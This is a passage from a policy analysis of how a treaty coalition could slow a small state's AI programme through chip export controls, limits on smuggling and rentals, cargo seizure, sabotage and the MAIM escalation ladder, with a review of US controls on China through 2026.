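Containment depends heavily on which countries join the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues are optimistic about a coalition led by both countries, which would have most of the chips and the largest export markets. Few countries with many chips could withstand losing trade with both at once.

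Even that coalition could not rely on denying chips forever. Suppose it stopped every delivery to State N, and none of State N's 5,000 chips ever failed. Those chips could still perform 3×10^25 FLOP in 180 days. If State N's algorithms improved threefold a year, the same run two and a half years later would match a 5×10^26 FLOP run today. With its monthly deliveries, State N would have reached that level in 15 months, so stopping them would delay it by about 15 months. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, State N would need nearly seven years without deliveries, and if they did not improve at all, it would never reach that level.

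The MIRI draft's limits on research are meant to slow such gains. The threefold figure comes from a period when laboratories around the world were competing and publishing their results. If members stopped doing that, State N would have to find most improvements by itself, and MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years to offset the coalition's advantage. That seems plausible for a small country. But Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft, found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, which is a reason to be cautious. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

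MIRI's coalition can also "disrupt" a dangerous project by cyberattack or by seizing hardware if denial fails. So its case is that partial membership would be enough if members were willing to use force. For diplomatic containment alone, the same reasoning supports the weaker conclusion that a coalition including China could delay a small importer for some years, and might use the time to persuade it to join. The coalition could do much less about a departing member that kept its chips.

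### Throttling in exchange for pacing

The argument changes if China is the state outside the treaty. In October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower frontier development, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib considered how the United States could get China to slow down too (*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 2026). They assume that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

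In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued that the rational American response to China's progress was to collaborate. The 2026 proposal is their first work on this subject to include a threat, but its goal is still an agreement.

If the United States and China slowed AI development by the same proportion, the country with far more compute would stay ahead. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) opens with an American telling a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is only one remark, but it suggests why a Chinese official might expect China to lose gradually under a treaty.

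A mutual deal would therefore have to limit the leader more than the follower. The MIRI draft does this by giving both countries the same low ceiling and the same veto, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead. Many supporters of chip controls want to preserve that lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* attributes to Anthropic and others the argument that the United States can slow its own development only if controls slow China as well. Controls meant to preserve a lead are hard to trade away, because the lead may be lost with them.

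Whatever the United States threatens to throttle, the threat can work only if China expects to be better off after complying. Let T be the cost to China of throttling and C the cost of slowing its AI programme. Let p be the chance that the United States throttles it if it refuses, and q the chance that it does so even if China complies. Refusing then costs pT on average, and complying costs C + qT. China does better by complying only if

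(p − q)T > C.

If p is 90% and q is 10%, throttling has to harm China only 1.25 times as much as slowing down would. If q rises to 60%, it has to do more than three times as much harm. If China expects the same treatment whatever it does, p equals q and throttling gives it no reason to comply, however harmful it is. A benefit given only for compliance, such as supervised access to chips, would add to the left-hand side, which is why members can often use inducements and threats together.

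Recent American policy has done little to convince China that relief from controls depends on restraint. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. By December it had approved sales of a more capable chip, the H200. China got this relief because the companies paid, and it didn't have to slow anything in return. *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (Just Security, 2026) adds that the administration held back from new controls in response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting a trade truce. Then in November 2026 the administration tightened the rules the same week the two presidents met. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that controls change for reasons unrelated to China's conduct in AI.

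Choosing what to throttle is also difficult. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that China does not want the chips on offer. If so, renewed sales would be a poor reward. If Estevez is right, China would care more about chipmaking tools, but selling those would be harder to reverse. The United States can stop selling chips if China breaks a deal, and the chips already sold will age, while tools would let China make its own chips for years afterwards.

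### How denial can backfire

The most common objection to chip controls is that they push the target to build its own industry. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argued that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Rhodium Group, a research firm, has estimated how much this could matter by comparing the compute installed in the United States in 2030 with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

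| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Sell China remote access through American cloud companies | US has 5 times as much | US has 3 times as much |
| Enforce strict controls on chips and remote access | US has 17 times as much | US has 5 times as much |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns, but they achieve far more if China struggles to make chips. If Huang is right that strict controls cause Chinese production to grow quickly, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as if the United States had sold access and Chinese production had grown slowly. On these estimates, strict controls would then neither increase nor reduce the American lead in 2030.

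The objection could become stronger after that. A China with a large chip industry would be much harder to contain, and the United States would have lost most of its power to restrict it. But Rhodium Group reports that Beijing is already trying to do without American chips, so selling it more of them might not keep it dependent. State N cannot realistically make advanced chips by itself. It would need another supplier, and might well find one in China if China were outside the treaty.

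Denying chips to a state also affects buyers elsewhere who have no part in the dispute. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials think buyers there may pass them on to China. According to Morrison Foerster, qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt. A Brazilian company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in the same city without one. The AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier American plan for worldwide licensing, drew protests from industry and partner governments, and the Trump administration never enforced it.

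The MIRI draft would go even further by requiring non-members to get authorisation to buy any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better, a category that includes many ordinary chips for phones and cars. The treaty's technical body could approve such sales, but a carmaker in State N would depend on a body where its government has no seat.

This pressure can make a government less willing to compromise. Officials who want a national chip programme can point to the embargo as proof that they were right, and a leader who gives in to a public threat may look weak at home. Members can make their terms easier to accept by stating in advance what would end each measure. The MIRI draft requires a state that uses force to publish its conditions for stopping, but has no equivalent rule for sanctions. Members could, for example, tell State N that supervised access would begin when it stopped importing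 chips, and that they would lift financial sanctions once inspectors had counted the 5,000 chips it already had.

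## Have chip controls slowed anyone down?

American controls on chip sales to China are the main test so far of whether a government can slow an AI programme by denying it compute. The result is an imperfect guide to State N. China makes some of its own AI chips and can afford to build more factories. State N has to import every chip, so the same controls might hurt it much more. But State N also needs far fewer chips, and a smuggling network too small to meet Chinese demand might easily supply it with 1,000 a month.

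There are two other reasons for caution. First, Washington changed the controls so often that nobody has seen what a steady policy of denial would do. Second, American officials wanted to stay ahead of China, which is a different aim from holding it below a fixed ceiling. As a ceiling, the controls would count as a failure, because about two years after they began, DeepSeek released V3, trained with three times the compute the MIRI draft would allow.

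### Four years of changing rules

The Biden administration announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Of the main changes since then, some have tightened the controls and others have loosened them.

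| Date | Change | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on the most advanced AI chips | Tighter |
| October and November 2023 | Revised limits, and licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | 140 more companies on the Entity List, which bars them from buying American technology without a licence | Tighter |
| August 2025 | Some sales allowed in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
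| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for H200 chips | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad, and licences for five more countries | Tighter |

Companies found ways round the early limits. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials underestimated how much a developer could do by linking many slower chips. They also relied too heavily on a limit on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. A manufacturer could understate that speed, or sell a chip whose speed the buyer could adjust afterwards. The limits on Chinese factories, set at a threshold of 14 to 16 nanometres (smaller is more advanced), also failed. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

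The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and more memory. Until January 2026, American officials reviewed applications to sell it to China with a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review, under several conditions. An exporter may send China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

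Officials then approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to licence records the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). Tencent alone received permission for 150,000. Officials granted all these licences within six months (Reuters, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). If every chip arrived, China's stock would grow by almost 80% from the 1.12 million frontier chips that Epoch AI attributes to it.

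In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then Beijing was holding back purchases. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that Beijing was about to allow a limited number, which analysts saw as a temporary way to ease a "training bottleneck". ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). For much of 2026, China was reluctant to take the H200s that the United States was willing to sell, so the episode provides little evidence about what happens when a supplier relaxes its controls.

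### How many chips got through

Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, or nearly 19,000 a month. State N's whole monthly purchase would be about a twentieth of that.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), who work at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, give a larger figure in *No Red Flags*. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1 megawatt per 1,000 H100-equivalents, that is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 300 times State N's stock. The two estimates are hard to compare because one counts chips and the other measures power draw.

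Public trade statistics provide part of the evidence. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears in Taiwan's statistics as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan. Some mismatch is normal, but China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China.

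Ordinary servers fall in the same customs category, so Nanos and colleagues looked at prices. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade will be worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server and eight chips in each, that would be 220,000 chips. The true number could be lower, because some of the servers are ordinary, or higher, because these figures leave out re-exports from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe are the largest source.

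The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how slowly a government may act on its suspicions. American investigators were examining whether it supplied compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials, and that it delayed for months a proposal to blacklist the company. The affair became public in November, and Jensen Huang briefly lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive over it. On 23 November, hours after the board reinstated him, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

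Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that Commerce based the listing on a significant risk that the companies would divert chips, and that its notice did not assert they had done so. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Investigations in both countries were still under way when Liang (2026) reported on the decision in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The listing makes it very hard for the companies to buy more chips, but it does not recover any they already have.

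Renting was easier than smuggling and, until November, largely legal. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes several arrangements:

- In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a cloud company in Japan $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the deal was worth roughly 34,000 H100-equivalents. Tencent could use them to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in under three months.
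- INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 chips of the same generation in an Indonesian data centre. That is around 5,000 H100-equivalents, as many as State N owns.
- Alibaba and ByteDance used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

Tan notes that INF Tech's chips could fine-tune a frontier model but were orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and experts expect the largest runs to need millions by 2030, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. If they do, a leak of a few thousand chips would make little difference to who leads. Such a leak would matter a great deal under a treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because INF Tech could reach that ceiling in less than a week.

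The leaks are a failure of enforcement, but also evidence that the controls constrained Chinese companies. Those companies would have had little reason to pay middlemen, rent machines in Indonesia or seek millions of American chips if they could have got all they needed at home.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November mainly targets rented chips. A data centre in any country may now need a licence to provide Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than about 758 H100s. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), operators have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Those already serving customers for whom they need a licence have until mid-February 2027 to get one or face future export restrictions.

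Commerce requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and is threatening any country that tolerates evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese chip designer to have its products made in a foreign factory, because it leaves the factory fewer ways to show that a design is not a restricted AI chip.

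The rule had some effect within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans for such projects. In early December it was too soon to know how much compute Chinese companies had lost.

The rule still has gaps. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts and products that people see online. A company such as ByteDance runs recommenders and also trains language models, so an operator would need to know which of these the company was using the chips for, and may not be able to tell without intruding on the customer.

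The other gap is inside the United States. Tan explains that selling chips to an American data centre is not an export, so BIS has little power to stop the owner from renting them to a Chinese company. The Remote Access Security Act would treat remote access as an export. The bill had passed the House by May but was not yet law.

Tan also gives reasons for leaving rentals alone. American agencies may be able to learn what Chinese developers are doing on an American provider's machines. A government can use the threat of cutting off rentals only once, and acting too early gives up leverage it might need more later. By this reasoning, the United States gave something up with the November rule, even if the rule works. But a threat never carried out also loses its value, and in the meantime Chinese companies were training their best models on rented chips.

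### What strict enforcement might achieve

Rhodium Group's estimates of the 2030 compute gap, given earlier, come from two scenarios. In the strict one, the United States enforces limits on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. In the other, it lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. Both assume that officials close the smuggling routes and stop unregulated rentals, which they have not yet done.

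The American advantage is the compute installed in the United States divided by the compute available to Chinese companies. Strict enforcement doubles this advantage from 6 to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 or 5 times, depending on how many chips China can make. If the United States sells access, the advantage instead peaks at 7 times in 2027.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese production | 2030, fast Chinese production |
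|---|---|---|---|
| Sell access through American cloud companies | 14% | 20% | 33% |
| Enforce strict controls | 8% | 6% | 20% |

If American capacity is the same in both scenarios, strict enforcement leaves Chinese companies with about 40% less compute in 2027 than selling them access would. In 2030 it leaves them with 70% less if Chinese production grows slowly, but only 40% less if it grows quickly. These are large effects, but even the smallest share in the table would be an enormous amount of compute for State N.

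Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of technology executives in the White House to produce an outcome between these two scenarios. That seems likely, given how often the rules have changed since 2022.

### A large gap in compute, a small one in models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures might suggest. Zhipu's GLM-5, released in February 2026, scored just behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on popular coding tests, according to *Red Lines* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. In August, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but well behind them in chips and cloud computing.

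More recent estimates put the lag in months. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public American models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. All these figures may understate the gap between the countries, because the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released.

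Simple arithmetic explains much of the contrast. A developer with a sixth of the leader's compute does not produce models a sixth as good. It produces similar models later, once it has more chips and better algorithms. Suppose that both sides have equally good algorithms and devote the same share of their compute to their largest run. If the leader has g times as much compute, and the combined gains from chips and algorithms multiply what each side can do by r every year, the follower is

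ln g / ln r

years behind. The largest data centre has doubled in size every seven months, which is a factor of about 3.3 a year. With the threefold yearly gain from algorithms, r is about 9.8.

| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if chips and algorithms both improve | Lag if only algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 times | 9 months | 20 months |
| 12 times | 13 months | 27 months |
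| 17 times | 15 months | 31 months |

On these assumptions, a sixfold gap in compute means a lag of only nine months. Doubling the gap adds less than four months. The last column is closer to what would happen under a treaty that froze compute on both sides. The same gap would then mean a lag about twice as long, because the follower could no longer catch up by expanding its own data centres.

The measured lag is often shorter than nine months, probably for several reasons. One is that Chinese developers use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. CNAS accuses them of distilling American models to copy their abilities at a fraction of the cost. Distillation lets a follower avoid repeating some of the leader's work. It might also help State N, but American companies are trying to stop it, and Ahmed cites their crackdown as one reason Chinese models may fall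 further behind.

Chinese developers have also made good use of limited compute. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* links the low cost of DeepSeek's R1, which was comparable to OpenAI's o1, to several new algorithms in V3, the model R1 is based on. American companies use their extra compute to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train models, so some of their advantage appears in how many people can use a model rather than in its test scores.

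Measurements since CNAS (2025) do not show a steady widening of the gap in capability. CNAS reasonably expected the gap to widen as the controls took hold, because experiments and deployment should help the leader improve faster. Either this effect is slow, or leaks, distillation and better algorithms have offset it. This offers little encouragement to a government that wants to hold another country years behind the frontier, though it might encourage one that wants a few extra months.

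### Have the controls made China more self-reliant?

The controls could plausibly have helped China's chip industry. A company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, which then has more money and customers to help it improve. James reports that domestic chips led the Chinese market by August 2026. RealClearWire (2025) quotes Yole Group, a semiconductor analysis firm, as saying that China has sped up the development of an independent industry since the controls began. Yole put China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity at 21% and expected it to reach 30% by 2030.

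That capacity includes chips of every kind, many of which the United States has never stopped China from buying, so its growth cannot all be a response to controls on AI chips. Beijing was also supporting its chip industry long before 2022. In 2014, according to Contrary Research, it published a plan to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, with a state-backed fund of $26.1 billion. In 2026 it held back purchases of the H200 to protect its own suppliers, even though Washington was ready to sell, so it would probably have supported those suppliers without an embargo.

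Huang's supporters could answer that Beijing became so determined only because it had learned from the embargo not to rely on American chips. The H200 episode fits that explanation equally well, and nothing in the public record rules it out.

China's AI chips are still much weaker than Nvidia's. David Feith, who supports the controls, writes for the Hudson Institute that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Three months after going on sale, Huawei's Ascend 950PR was still behind Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Comparing single chips makes China look weaker than it is, because a developer can link many slow chips together. China may also be able to power them, since Goujon and colleagues rate it ahead in energy. But to match its rivals' computing power, China would need to make several times as many chips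 as Nvidia sells them, and its factories do not have the best tools.

Controls on chip sales therefore increase demand for Huawei's products, while controls on chipmaking tools limit how many it can supply. A government worried about China becoming self-reliant could relax the chip controls and keep the tool controls. The United States did roughly that with the H200, but Beijing was reluctant to buy it, so Huawei kept most of its protected market.

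To settle the argument, researchers would need to know how many AI chips China would have made if its compances had stayed free to buy from Nvidia. No country offers a clean comparison. Chinese cloud companies' purchase records could give a partial answer if they showed whether orders from Huawei rose each time Washington tightened the rules and fell each time it loosened them. Beijing's own restrictions would complicate that comparison, since companies may have bought Huawei chips because Beijing told them to. Researchers could also compare AI chips with other industries that Beijing has subsidised and nobody has embargoed. If those grew just as quickly, the controls probably added little to the growth of Chinese chipmaking.

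The delay to Chinese models is hard to measure for a similar reason. Those models should be compared with the ones that Chinese developers would have built with unlimited access to American chips, and some of those might have been ahead of American models. A three-month lag behind American models could therefore mean that the controls caused a much longer delay. The best evidence would be internal records of training runs that developers postponed, shrank or cancelled for lack of chips, but developers have little reason to publish them.

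## How would targeted interdiction work?

To stop the chips that export controls miss, members would have to seize them in transit, or disable or destroy them after State N installed them. The time gained would depend heavily on whether State N could still buy replacements.

### Stopping a shipment

The usual model for seizing cargo is the case of the BBC China, a German-owned freighter. In 2003 American and British intelligence learned that it was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which was trying to enrich uranium. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts for the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, and the network had sent them through Dubai. In October, after the ship passed through the Suez Canal, the German government asked the ship's owner to divert it to Taranto, in Italy. The owner agreed, and officials there removed five containers.

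The ship's owner cooperated and Italy had jurisdiction over its own port, so nobody had to board the ship by force. This made the operation closer to containment than to interdiction, although Libya had no say in it. The operation was also incomplete, since Libya later reported receiving another container of parts from the same ship. Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear programme, but it had been in secret talks with Britain and the United States since March, so the seizure was at most one of its reasons.

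Earlier that year President George W. Bush had announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), under which governments promise to help one another stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods. Shortly before the announcement, Spanish forces had boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen but had to let it go because they had no legal grounds to keep the cargo. More than 100 governments have endorsed the PSI, though China has not. The PSI has no headquarters and creates no new legal powers. Participants share intelligence, search ships in their own ports or under their own flags, and consider requests from others to board their ships. American officials later disagreed about whether the PSI deserved any credit for the interdiction of the BBC China.

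A compute treaty could copy this arrangement, but AI chips would be harder to intercept than centrifuge parts. State N's monthly delivery of 1,000 chips fits in 125 servers, which weigh about 130 kg each, or 16 tonnes in total. One cargo aircraft can easily carry them. If it flies straight from a willing supplier, members cannot quietly divert it, and forcing it to land would be much more dangerous than searching a ship. The cargo would also be harder to identify as part of a weapons programme or other prohibited project, because a server bound for State N's programme is identical to one bound for a bank, whereas Libya had no plausible civilian use for its centrifuge parts.

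Each seizure would cost State N about $50 million and delay its chip buildup by a month. If members caught one delivery in five, State N would need 14 months instead of 11 to gather enough chips for a 180-day run of 10^26 FLOP. If they caught half, it would need nearly two years. Unlike most of the measures below, seizure is reversible, because members could return cargo they had taken by mistake.

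### Sabotage, seen and unseen

Once the chips are running, members could interfere with training. An insider might tamper with the data, or hackers might subtly degrade the run, so that the finished model performs poorly. Training is hard to predict even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Frequent hardware failures would also help hide it. At the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, State N's 5,000 chips would have two or three interruptions a day, and its engineers might mistake one caused by sabotage for another routine failure.

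Sabotage of this kind destroys computing time but leaves the chips intact, so its value depends on how long the training run takes. If an attacker ruined a six-day run of 10^24 FLOP, State N could start again the following week. Ruining a 180-day run could delay it by up to six months, though probably less, because developers test a model as they train it and can go back to an earlier saved copy. Secrecy also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because a government that blames the failure on incompetent engineers may replace them but has no new reason to negotiate.

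An open cyberattack might delete code, or shut down a data centre's cooling or power. State N would notice at once. The attacker could still deny responsibility, but after years of sanctions, State N would have few suspects other than the treaty's members. Recovery might take days if the attack only switched systems off, or months if it broke equipment that State N had to order from abroad.

### Strikes on power, buildings and factories

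Cutting off electricity works much better against a large programme than against a small one. A handful of diesel generators could supply the 5 megawatts that State N's chips draw. Generators could not easily replace the supply to a site using a gigawatt, and buyers of large transformers have recently had to wait two years or more. If the site shares its power station with a city, the attack also cuts power to the city's homes and hospitals.

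A strike on the data centre can destroy the chips. If State N kept all 5,000 in one building, it would need five months of deliveries to replace them. It would also need a new building, and the fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build. If it had spread the chips evenly over five sites, losing one site would set it back by one month's deliveries. Members who bombed State N without cutting off its chip supply could expect to have to bomb it again. If an effective embargo were already in place, the same strike could halt the programme for years.

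State N has no chip plants to attack, though China does. An advanced plant would take years to rebuild and re-equip. But destroying a plant would not affect the chips it has already made, and many plants also make chips for phones and cars.

The table compares these measures for State N, except in the last row. The times are rough estimates for the case where State N can still buy what it needs.

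| Measure | What the target loses | Time to replace | Can the attacker deny it? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing a monthly shipment | 1,000 chips | One month | Rarely | Yes, by returning the chips |
| Covert sabotage of training | Computing time | Six days for a 10^24 FLOP run, up to six months for a 180-day run | Often | No, but the chips still work |
| Open cyberattack | Code, cooling or power | Days to months | It can deny authorship | Sometimes |
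| Strike on the power supply | Electricity | Weeks for 5 megawatts, years for a very large site | With difficulty | No |
| Strike on a data centre | Up to 5,000 chips and the building | Five months or more | With difficulty | No |
| Strike on a chip plant | Future chips | Years | With difficulty | No |

Scher and colleagues considered a much more thorough version of the same idea, in which all governments would agree to shut down chip production or destroy existing chips. They point out that anyone who then wanted to build superintelligence would first have to learn to make chips, which is slow and hard to hide. They decided against this approach because they think governments can track chips and check how people use them, so the extra delay may not be worth losing every AI service that runs on the chips.

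### The MAIM ladder

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think a superpower would sabotage a rival's AI project before it reached superintelligence, because the rival might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Either outcome would threaten the superpower's survival. This is the reasoning behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which they believe already describes relations between the United States and China, without any treaty.

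Their example of an escalation ladder has five rungs:

1. Espionage against a developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, which includes stealing model weights, degrading training runs and making chips fail more often.
3. Overt sabotage, such as deleting code or launching cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that serve them.
4. Physical attacks on those data centres or power plants.
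5. Broader hostilities, meaning attacks on many data centres or threats against things unconnected with AI.

They expect the lower rungs to be enough and call physical attacks "likely unnecessary". They want governments to develop better cyberattacks so that leaders do not feel forced to choose between bombing and doing nothing.

Several of their proposals are meant to keep a maiming attack from turning into a war. Rivals would explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that neither mistook a cyberattack for the opening of something larger. They would build big data centres far from cities. They would accept AI-assisted inspections that revealed only whether a site was training a dangerous new model, so that nobody needed to attack a data centre that was just running chatbots. They could also install joint off-switches. And they would agree not to fortify their sites, much as the Anti-Ballistic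 Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences in order to keep both superpowers vulnerable. (Whether all this would keep the peace is a separate argument.)

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that fortification would work. They estimate that burying a data centre takes three to five times as long as building one above ground, and that total spending on the largest project could reach several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still attack a buried data centre. These objections are reasonable for the world's largest supercomputer but much weaker for State N, which would need to bury only a 5-megawatt data centre and might find an old mine adequate.

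State N also fits the theory badly because MAIM assumes two sides that can each cripple the other's AI projects, and State N has few means of stopping training in the members' own countries. For small hostile states, Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on denying them chips, using licences, inspections, and chips that shut down if moved to the wrong country. Members could still choose options from the MAIM ladder to use against State N.

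### Permission to act under Article XII

Article XII of the MIRI draft treaty lets any member take Protective Actions when it has "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to. The target can be a member, a state that never joined or one that has left. Protective Actions may go as far as military strikes on AI hardware, but they must be necessary and proportionate.

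Force is supposed to be a last resort. A member would normally first try trade restrictions or sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it may skip these steps in an emergency or when time is short. Members would find it hard to claim that time was short if they had been watching State N add 1,000 chips a month, though the claim would be more plausible against a former member that left with 100,000 chips.

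When it acts, or as soon as security allows, the member must publish a statement that explains its purpose, names the activities and assets it is attacking, sets out the conditions for stopping and promises to stop once the target meets them. It must then stop if any of the following happens:

- The coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended.
- The target gives up or destroys its chips, and someone verifies this.
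- The acting member itself decides that the threat has passed.

Other members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate against it. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. If the council finds it unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can impose extra monitoring on the member responsible, require that member to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against that member.

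That review would do little to restrain the United States and China, the countries most able to use force, because either could veto a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate also binds only members, and State N has promised nothing. State N also wouldn't get the same chance as a member to clear up a suspicion. A member has 36 hours to acknowledge another member's concern and five days to answer it. The council may ask a non-member for information, but the draft sets no timetable for this.

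The public statement also suits an air strike, which everyone will notice, better than covert sabotage, which works only while the target does not know about it. A member using sabotage could keep postponing the statement on grounds of security. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar treaties often leave the threat of force unstated, but they include it because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and because clear rules may make the power harder to misuse.

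### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Governments had spied on and hacked data centres for years, but none had deliberately bombed commercial ones in wartime before 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February that year. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone damaged an AWS site in Bahrain when it came down nearby. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that AWS described structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

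AWS divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate data centres that back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so backup plans that relied on the other zones failed. The outage affected banks and payment services, among other customers.

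On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, according to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*. Later that month, drone attacks again disrupted AWS in Bahrain (Arab News, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). In early April another Iranian drone reportedly hit an Amazon site in Bahrain, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

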